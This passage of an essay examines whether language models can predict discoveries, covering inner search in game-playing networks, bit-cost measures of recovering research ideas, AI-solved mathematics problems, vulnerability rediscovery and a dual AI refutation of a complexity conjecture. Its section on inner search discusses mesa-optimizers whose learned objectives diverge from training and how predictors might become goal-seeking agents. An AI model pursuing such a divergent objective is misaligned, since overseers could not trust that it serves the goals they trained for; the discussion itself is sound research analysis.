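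The recurrent design lets this network spend more computation on a hard level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict the network's actions about 50 steps in advance from its internal plan. They also showed that training had encouraged it to walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it time to finish planning. A language model can do something similar only by writing more tokens before it answers.

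### Records that include the failed attempts

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used the number game Countdown to test what happens when a record keeps the failed attempts. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example of such a record, where the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, but adding or subtracting the leftover 3 gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 gives 10. An outcome-only record would contain just the last two sums.

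Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on full search records and another on only the best solution paths. The model trained on the search records was 25 percent more accurate at finding solutions, even though the records came from imperfect solvers. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57 percent of the 500,000 examples ended in a correct solution.

Full records make the predictor's task easier because each line requires only a little arithmetic on the lines above it. The model can search step by step in the text it writes, so it doesn't have to fit the whole search into its layers before the first token. However, a perfect predictor of these records would also reproduce their failures and solve only about 57 percent of similar problems.

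The record of an exhaustive search can also quickly outgrow the amount of text a model can process at once. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Stream of Search therefore relies on solvers that follow rules of thumb, which produce shorter records but find fewer solutions. For most theorems and inventions, there is no full record of the search to train on.

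In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs (networks of linked points), with a practically unlimited supply of examples. When the mix of examples was well chosen, the transformers learned to search small graphs. They worked on all the points at once, building up the set of points reachable from each one. Each layer combined these sets into larger ones, so the number of points covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and neither using larger transformers nor having them write out their steps solved the problem. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, a copying shortcut had kept models from learning to plan. Saparov's result suggests that learning to search can be difficult even when the training examples are chosen to prevent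 such shortcuts.

Larger language models may be less limited in this way. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

### From inner search to goals

If a predictor runs its own search, it might also have its own aims. Evan Hubinger and four coauthors introduced the standard terms for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A *mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer that training has produced inside a model. Its objective can differ from the one used in training, since training only selects for behavior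 that does well on the training data.

The definition is broad enough that the rule 30 networks may meet it, if they really do test candidate starting rows. Their objective would be to find a row that fits the cells seen so far. That objective concerns a row that already exists and does not rank states of the world, and the search would end once the network makes its prediction.

This supports the view that inner search is a subroutine for prediction. During pretraining, the model's outputs can't change the next token, so training rewards inner search when it makes predictions more accurate and never for influencing events. A model that predicts a chess player's next move may need to search for strong moves, or for tempting mistakes if the player is a beginner. In each case the goal belongs to the player, and the model drops it when the text moves on.

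On the opposing view, a search of this kind could develop into an agent. The same machinery can look for ways to reach a beginner's, a grandmaster's or a fraudster's goal, so all it lacks is one lasting objective. This change might not show up in the loss, because a model that predicted well to serve some other objective would score the same as one that simply predicted well. Developers also rarely stop at pretraining. When they add reinforcement learning or let a model operate a computer, its outputs affect what happens next, and training can begin to reward plans that work.

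Leela shows that turning a predictor into a player may take very little. Its network predicts the moves that a search would favor, and a program that always plays the top one is a strong chess player, without any change to the network. But the network's later layers can override a checkmate that its internal look-ahead has found, so the look-ahead's objective isn't a reliable guide to how the whole network behaves.

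The Sokoban network is a clearer case of an agent, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from it that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network's objective also differs slightly from the one it was trained on. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values in the network's maps don't depend on path length. The network usually chooses the shorter path only because shorter paths tend to connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They call the mismatch benign and consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal.

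The Sokoban network learned by acting and receiving rewards, so it is evidence of what reinforcement learning can produce. None of these experiments found a comparable agent in a network that was trained only to predict. The subroutine view fits the evidence on such networks better, but that evidence comes from cellular automata and chess, which offer few goals for a model to adopt. It is much less reassuring about a language model that learns to search during pretraining and is then trained to get results.

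## How well actual discoveries can be predicted

Researchers can compute the right answer for rule 30 or a chess position and see how close a network comes to it. Nobody can compute the lowest possible loss on next month's research papers, but researchers can measure how much help a model needs to arrive at a particular paper's idea, and count how often people or machines working separately make the same finding.

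### Paying for hints

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) uses a version of Twenty Questions to measure how much help a language model needs to arrive at the main idea of a paper it hasn't seen. This model, the *generator*, asks multiple-choice questions and states beforehand how probable it considers each answer. Another model, the *guide*, has a summary of the paper and can communicate only by picking answers. If the generator gave the chosen answer probability p, the answer counts as log2(1/p) bits of help. When the generator submits an idea, a judge model decides whether it matches the paper's. If the judge accepts the idea in only a fraction q of repeated evaluations, this adds another log2(1/q) bits to the total.

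Their illustration uses ResNet, a design for image-recognition networks. The generator outputs a question about the field and assigns probabilities of 45 percent to language processing, 30 percent to computer vision and 25 percent to robotics. The guide picks computer vision, an answer that takes 1.74 bits to encode. After three answers, totaling 7.38 bits, the generator submits the right idea.

Now let the same generator run without a guide and pick its own answers at random, using the probabilities it stated. It will give the same three answers with probability 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 170. In general, if a guided run costs K bits, an unguided run retraces it and passes the judge with probability at least 2^−K. The cost varies from run to run, so the theorem takes an average:

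unguided success probability ≥ average of 2^−K ≥ 2^−(average K).

If K is 60 bits in half the guided runs and 80 bits in the other half, its average is 70 bits, but the average of 2^−K is about 2^−61, because almost all of it comes from the 60-bit runs. A cleverer guide doesn't weaken the theorem, because K includes the bits for every answer the generator receives. The same argument turned a good predictor into a solver, but here it applies to ideas instead of exact text. It also turns Gowers's informal measure, the length of the hints that experts would need, into something we can compute.

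### Eighty-seven papers

Wen and colleagues tested five generators on 87 deep learning papers from May to September 2026. Each had been the day's most popular paper on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and research. The researchers excluded papers that any generator could recall from the title alone. To pass, an idea had to include the paper's central object, such as a method, and the principle that makes it work.

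Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits, with a median of 69.9. Anthropic's Opus 5 needed 70.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.6, so the three were practically tied. They differed more on the harder papers. To recover 80 percent of the ideas, Fable 5.1 needed up to 104.3 bits per paper and Opus 5 up to 141.3. None of the five generators predicted even the general direction of the Kimi K3 technical report, which combines many new techniques.

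Picking one of the three leading models at random before each run lowered the median to 55.8 bits. The choice adds only log2(3), or 1.6 bits, and the combination benefits from whichever model suits a paper.

For comparison, gzip needed a median of 5,712 bits to store the summaries of the same papers word for word. Most of that gap doesn't come from predicting research. GLM 5.3, a model with public weights, needed 1,147 bits for the exact words of a summary but only 102 for the idea. The rest encoded phrasing and details that the judge didn't require.

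In one successful run, the target was SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. The first 11.9 bits were enough to identify the research field. By 32.8 bits the generator had proposed a library of reusable skills, and by 48.2 bits a shared hub where a language model checks the contributions. By 62.0 bits it had added a scheme for organizing the skills and their relations, and the judge accepted the idea at 64.1 bits.

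In Opus 5's successful runs, about 15 of the 72 bits were used to identify the field and the type of contribution, and 44 to identify missing concepts. Nearly half of those 44 bits were used when none of the model's suggested phrases was right, so it had to guess the first two letters of the concept and have the guide confirm them. The concepts that made a paper new were often not among the model's first guesses.

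More reasoning did little to reduce the number of bits needed to recover a paper's idea. On a separate set of 40 papers, with a looser judge, raising Fable 5.1's reasoning effort from high to the maximum lowered the median from 48.9 to 46.6 bits. The same change raised Opus 5's median from 45.0 to 54.6 bits, although the model then recovered all 40 ideas instead of 39. If the bits mostly made up for a lack of computation, we would expect a larger improvement. Much of the information they supply is probably about what a particular group of researchers chose to do, which no amount of computation can provide.

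### What 70 bits means

A probability of 2^−70 is one in about 1.2 × 10^21. A program that produced a million ideas a second at those odds would take about 37 million years on average to find the target.

The true odds are better than this, possibly much better, because the theorem gives only a lower bound. It counts only the path the guide found, but other sequences of questions can lead to the same idea. If a thousand separate paths each took 70 bits, the total probability would be about 2^−60. Wen and colleagues also consider their set of questions far from optimal, and a better set would reduce the number of bits measured without any change to the model.

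These are the odds of one particular idea, and the odds of having some good idea can be much higher. A particular bridge hand comes up about once in 635 billion deals, which is 39 bits, yet roughly a third of hands are strong enough to open the bidding. A model that spread half its probability evenly over 2^69 different good ideas would have a good idea half the time, though each idea would have a probability of 2^-70, or 70 bits. Nobody knows how many good ideas there are at a given moment, so we can't use the result to estimate how often a model has one. Wen and colleagues make the same point about text: a model can write a good paragraph that had almost no chance of coming out in exactly those words.

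The median cost therefore measures prediction. A researcher couldn't use it to plan a search, because the judge compares each idea with the finished paper. Without the paper, a researcher would need to run experiments to find out whether an idea was any good, and the protocol doesn't test whether the model can tell good ideas from bad ones.

### Ten unpublished proofs

Referees can check an answer in mathematics without knowing in advance what it looks like. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which four AI systems together solved seven of ten research problems with unpublished solutions. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, and the organizers discarded one candidate problem because a model had immediately reduced it to a known result. The systems had up to 24 hours and no human help, and 30 experts graded the 39 solutions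 without knowing which system had produced them.

The referees accepted 17 solutions, some subject to minor revisions. Because the organizers had the human proofs, they could also compare the arguments.

| Problem | Accepted solutions | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | One has ideas very similar to the human proof; the other two resemble each other |
| 2 | 3 | All follow an earlier paper by the mathematician who posed the problem |
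| 3 | 1 | Proves a family of cases that appears to be new |
| 5 | 1 | Uses a new method and proves a stronger intermediate result |
| 6 | 2 | At least one follows the human strategy |
| 7 | 4 | All give similar counterexamples |
| 9 | 3 | Three different answers, all different from the human one |

Problem 9 shows the difference between solving and predicting most clearly. It asks for a *combinatorial interpretation* of certain whole numbers, which means describing, for each number, a collection of exactly that many objects. One accepted answer counts ordered ways of dividing up a set, another counts pairs made of a permutation and a partition, and the third counts ordered divisions of a set together with two extra integers. All three are correct, but a system that had given a high probability to its own answer appearing in the mathematicians' paper would have had a large log loss.

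Problem 3 asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The accepted solution settled the question for a family of values that no one seems to have treated before, but it missed a link to a known conjecture. Through that link, an existing theorem would have covered all sufficiently small values.

Problem 2 is the opposite of Problem 9, because the earlier paper gave solvers and predictors the same starting point.

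The mathematicians who posed Problem 8 gave a strong AI system a 60 to 70 percent chance of finding the right construction and a 40 to 50 percent chance of verifying it clearly. None of the four solutions passed, though one needed only major revisions. Failure on one problem at near-even odds is little evidence that the forecast was bad.

Such forecasts also go out of date quickly. First Proof (2026) reported on October 14 that the best system solved nine of the ten new problems in a third batch, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. For each of the ten, at least one system found a correct solution. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, although he still thinks settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

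### Two hundred recent conjectures

First Proof selected problems that call for a nonstandard insight, so it probably understates how predictable ordinary results are. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers, with up to three attempts at each. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Other runs of the same models checked these answers and accepted 84 percent, but no experts checked them.

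A predictor has close to even odds of guessing whether such a conjecture is true, since 56 percent of the proposed resolutions were counterexamples. But the counterexamples are often easy to guess. Of those from the first two attempts that passed the check, the models classified about 60 percent as *off-the-shelf*, meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The rest were standard modifications of such examples. If a specialist's list has 20 entries and each is equally likely to work, naming the right one takes about 4.3 bits.

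Some of these results are less impressive than they seem. One counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a ring of five points. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the mathematicians meant to exclude such cases but worded their conjectures carelessly. The six counterexamples from the third attempt typically took more invention or a longer argument.

### Finding the same flaw twice

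Intelligence agencies that keep a software vulnerability secret so they can use it have reason to ask how soon someone else will find it. In 2017, two groups estimated this from different data.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined about 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year, and under 1 percent within 90 days. The average flaw remained undisclosed for 6.9 years.

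In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports among 4,307 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. Between 15 and 20 percent of the vulnerabilities had more than one independent discoverer within a year.

Both figures could be right. Browsers attract an unusual number of searchers, many of whom use the same automated tools. A group that builds secret exploits presumably prefers flaws that others are likely to miss. The RAND figure also doesn't count outsiders who found a flaw and kept quiet.

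If outsiders find a random 6 percent of all flaws in a year, they will also find about 6 percent of the flaws one searcher already holds. The rediscovery rate then estimates the share of all flaws that outsiders have found. But if everyone looks in the same places, the rate will be higher than that share. So even the higher figure of 15 to 20 percent doesn't show that searchers have found a fifth of all flaws.

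A rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent corresponds to 4.1 bits, and a rate of 20 percent to 2.3 bits. Both are far smaller than the 70 bits for a research idea, but the rates cover a year's work by everyone else in the field rather than one attempt. They also concern only the flaw, which can be exploited in more than one way.

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan asked o3, then a new OpenAI model, to look for a flaw he had already found in Linux's file-sharing code. Given about 3,300 relevant lines, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, or 3.6 bits. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, or 6.6 bits, but it also found a similar one that nobody had reported. Newer models are much more capable, so these rates are out of date. The experiment still shows how much choosing the code to examine helps a model, and that a model with poor odds of finding one flaw may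 still find another.

### Multiple discovery in science

Scientists often make the same discovery separately. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telegraph, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. Robert Merton later examined 264 cases, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had more.

The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to picking apples blindfolded. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three and 19 get more. The counts for two and three are close to Merton's. In this model, about 42 percent of the discoveries made have more than one discoverer.

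The fit between Price's model and Merton's list is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Merton collected only multiple discoveries, so his list can't confirm how many discoveries have a single discoverer, and Price could choose the number of apples in his model to improve the fit. The model also assumes that scientists pick at random, but they choose topics that have just become feasible and stop when someone else publishes.

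Inventions that count as the same discovery can differ in their details, so a history of multiple discovery helps less in predicting a record the more detail the record contains. In 1837, William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented an electric telegraph in England with five needles that pointed at letters on a board. In the same year, Samuel Morse was developing one in the United States that marked code on a paper strip. Someone who knew the state of electrical science in 1835 could have predicted that a telegraph was coming, but to predict the text of Morse's patent they would also have needed his code.

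### Two refutations of one hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a recent multiple discovery, made by two AI models. According to the provenance statement of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates OpenAI's first preprint to October 17. Anthropic describes the two results as independent and concurrent.

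The conjecture had stood since 1999, so two refutations in about a day are unlikely to be pure coincidence. The two companies' models had probably reached the necessary ability at around the same time, and famous open problems are an obvious test. The models had also learned from much the same literature. Someone who knew all this in September could reasonably have expected that if one company's model refuted the conjecture, the other's soon would too.

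The two results are very similar when described briefly. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists, their running times have the same form, and neither is of practical use. But their methods differ, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, which he wrote with the help of Claude models.

Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network where every point is linked to every other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each point has a table with a number for every combination of strings on its links. The goal is to multiply the matching table entries for each choice of strings, then add up the products. With three points, this amounts to multiplying three matrices and summing the diagonal of the result.

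Adding up all the choices directly would take too long. The algorithm therefore treats each point as if it had its own copy of every string and checks that the copies at the two ends of a link agree. It rewrites these checks as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation. Then it merges groups of points into a smaller network of the same kind and repeats the procedure. The paper cites several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people would have expected to be relevant to logic puzzles.

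Majdoddin defines a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's but not OpenAI's, and proves that a large group of algorithms in this class can't beat the best earlier methods for general 3SAT until a formula has about 2^6000 variables. By his estimates, Anthropic's original version starts to beat those methods at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and OpenAI's main version needs at least 2^(1.09 × 10^10). So the two teams' proofs differ in more than notation. After reading either paper, a predictor could have given high probability to the other's main theorem but would still have lost many bits on the argument.

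The next developments were easier to predict. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity over the best running time, as Computational Complexity reported. About a month after the original announcements, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, drew attention to a simpler refutation by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, in a paper whose title begins *Counting from Geographic Information Retrieval*. Mathematicians nearly always simplify important proofs, so anyone could have predicted in October that a shorter version would appear, but the connection to geographic information retrieval would have been much harder to predict.

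Some consequences required hardly any search. Majdoddin points out that another conjecture, about satisfying as many conditions of a formula as possible, is also false. This follows from either refutation by a translation researchers already knew, although neither company's paper mentions it.

### Easier forecasts

Many forecasts about research don't require producing the finding. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues gave models two competing ideas for the same goal and asked which would score better in experiments. Identifying the better of two ideas takes 1 bit of information. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it look up papers, and it was right 77 percent of the time. Models without this training did no better than chance.

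In language processing, the trained system scored 64.4 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts. On unpublished ideas, it scored 63.6 percent. If it stated 63.6 percent confidence every time, its log loss would be 0.95 bits, so it would remove only about a twentieth of the uncertainty. That can still help a laboratory decide which of a hundred experiments to run first, but someone has to supply the ideas.

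Judging a proposal is also different from predicting how it will turn out. In a follow-up to an earlier study of AI-generated research ideas, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out both human and AI proposals. Ratings fell more for the AI proposals than for the human ones once reviewers saw the results. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human. Those labels are opinions, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a model can predict what will work.

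Researchers can also forecast what a field will study without forecasting what it will find. Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network of about 64,000 concepts from AI papers, linking two concepts if they had appeared together. They then tested how well different methods could predict which unlinked pairs researchers would combine in the next few years. The best methods relied on simple features of the network, such as how many links each concept already had. Picking out one pair among 2 billion with no such information would take 31 bits, so a good forecast provides a lot of information. But researchers still have to work out how to connect the two topics.

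Other tests give the model such information at the start. Wen, Ma and Liang mention one that gives a model the two earlier papers on which a new one builds. They object that tests like this don't measure how much information the hint contains, which could be more than the model adds. If any two of a million papers could have been the sources, naming them takes 39 bits, over half the number Fable 5.1 needed for a typical idea.

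### Falling loss on OpenAI's code

The loss figures OpenAI published in November 2026 for its own code come from a much broader kind of prediction, so they don't directly measure how many discoveries models make. The loss has fallen faster since early 2026, and newer models are also making more discoveries, so the two trends probably share a cause.

Like the key idea of a proof, a single new idea hardly affects the average loss. Predicting a 70-bit idea with certainty would lower the loss on a 10,000-token file by 0.007 bits per token. The recent drop of about 0.156 a year is more than 20 times as large, whichever of the usual units it is in. Better guesses about variable names, function calls and the company's coding habits could account for the whole drop.

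The number of bits an idea requires can change without further pretraining. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share the same pretrained base model and differ only in the training that followed. On the test with the looser judge, the median fell from 100.6 bits to 53.4, a change that the base model's loss would not have shown because it is the same for both. By the theorem, this drop raises the guaranteed probability of a typical idea by a factor of about 10^14. Part of the gain may come from better questions and better stated probabilities, and the guaranteed probability can rise more than the true one.

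OpenAI could learn more about new ideas by measuring the loss at the points where a file first departs from earlier code. But someone would have to find those points and check that the idea hadn't already appeared in a comment a few lines above.
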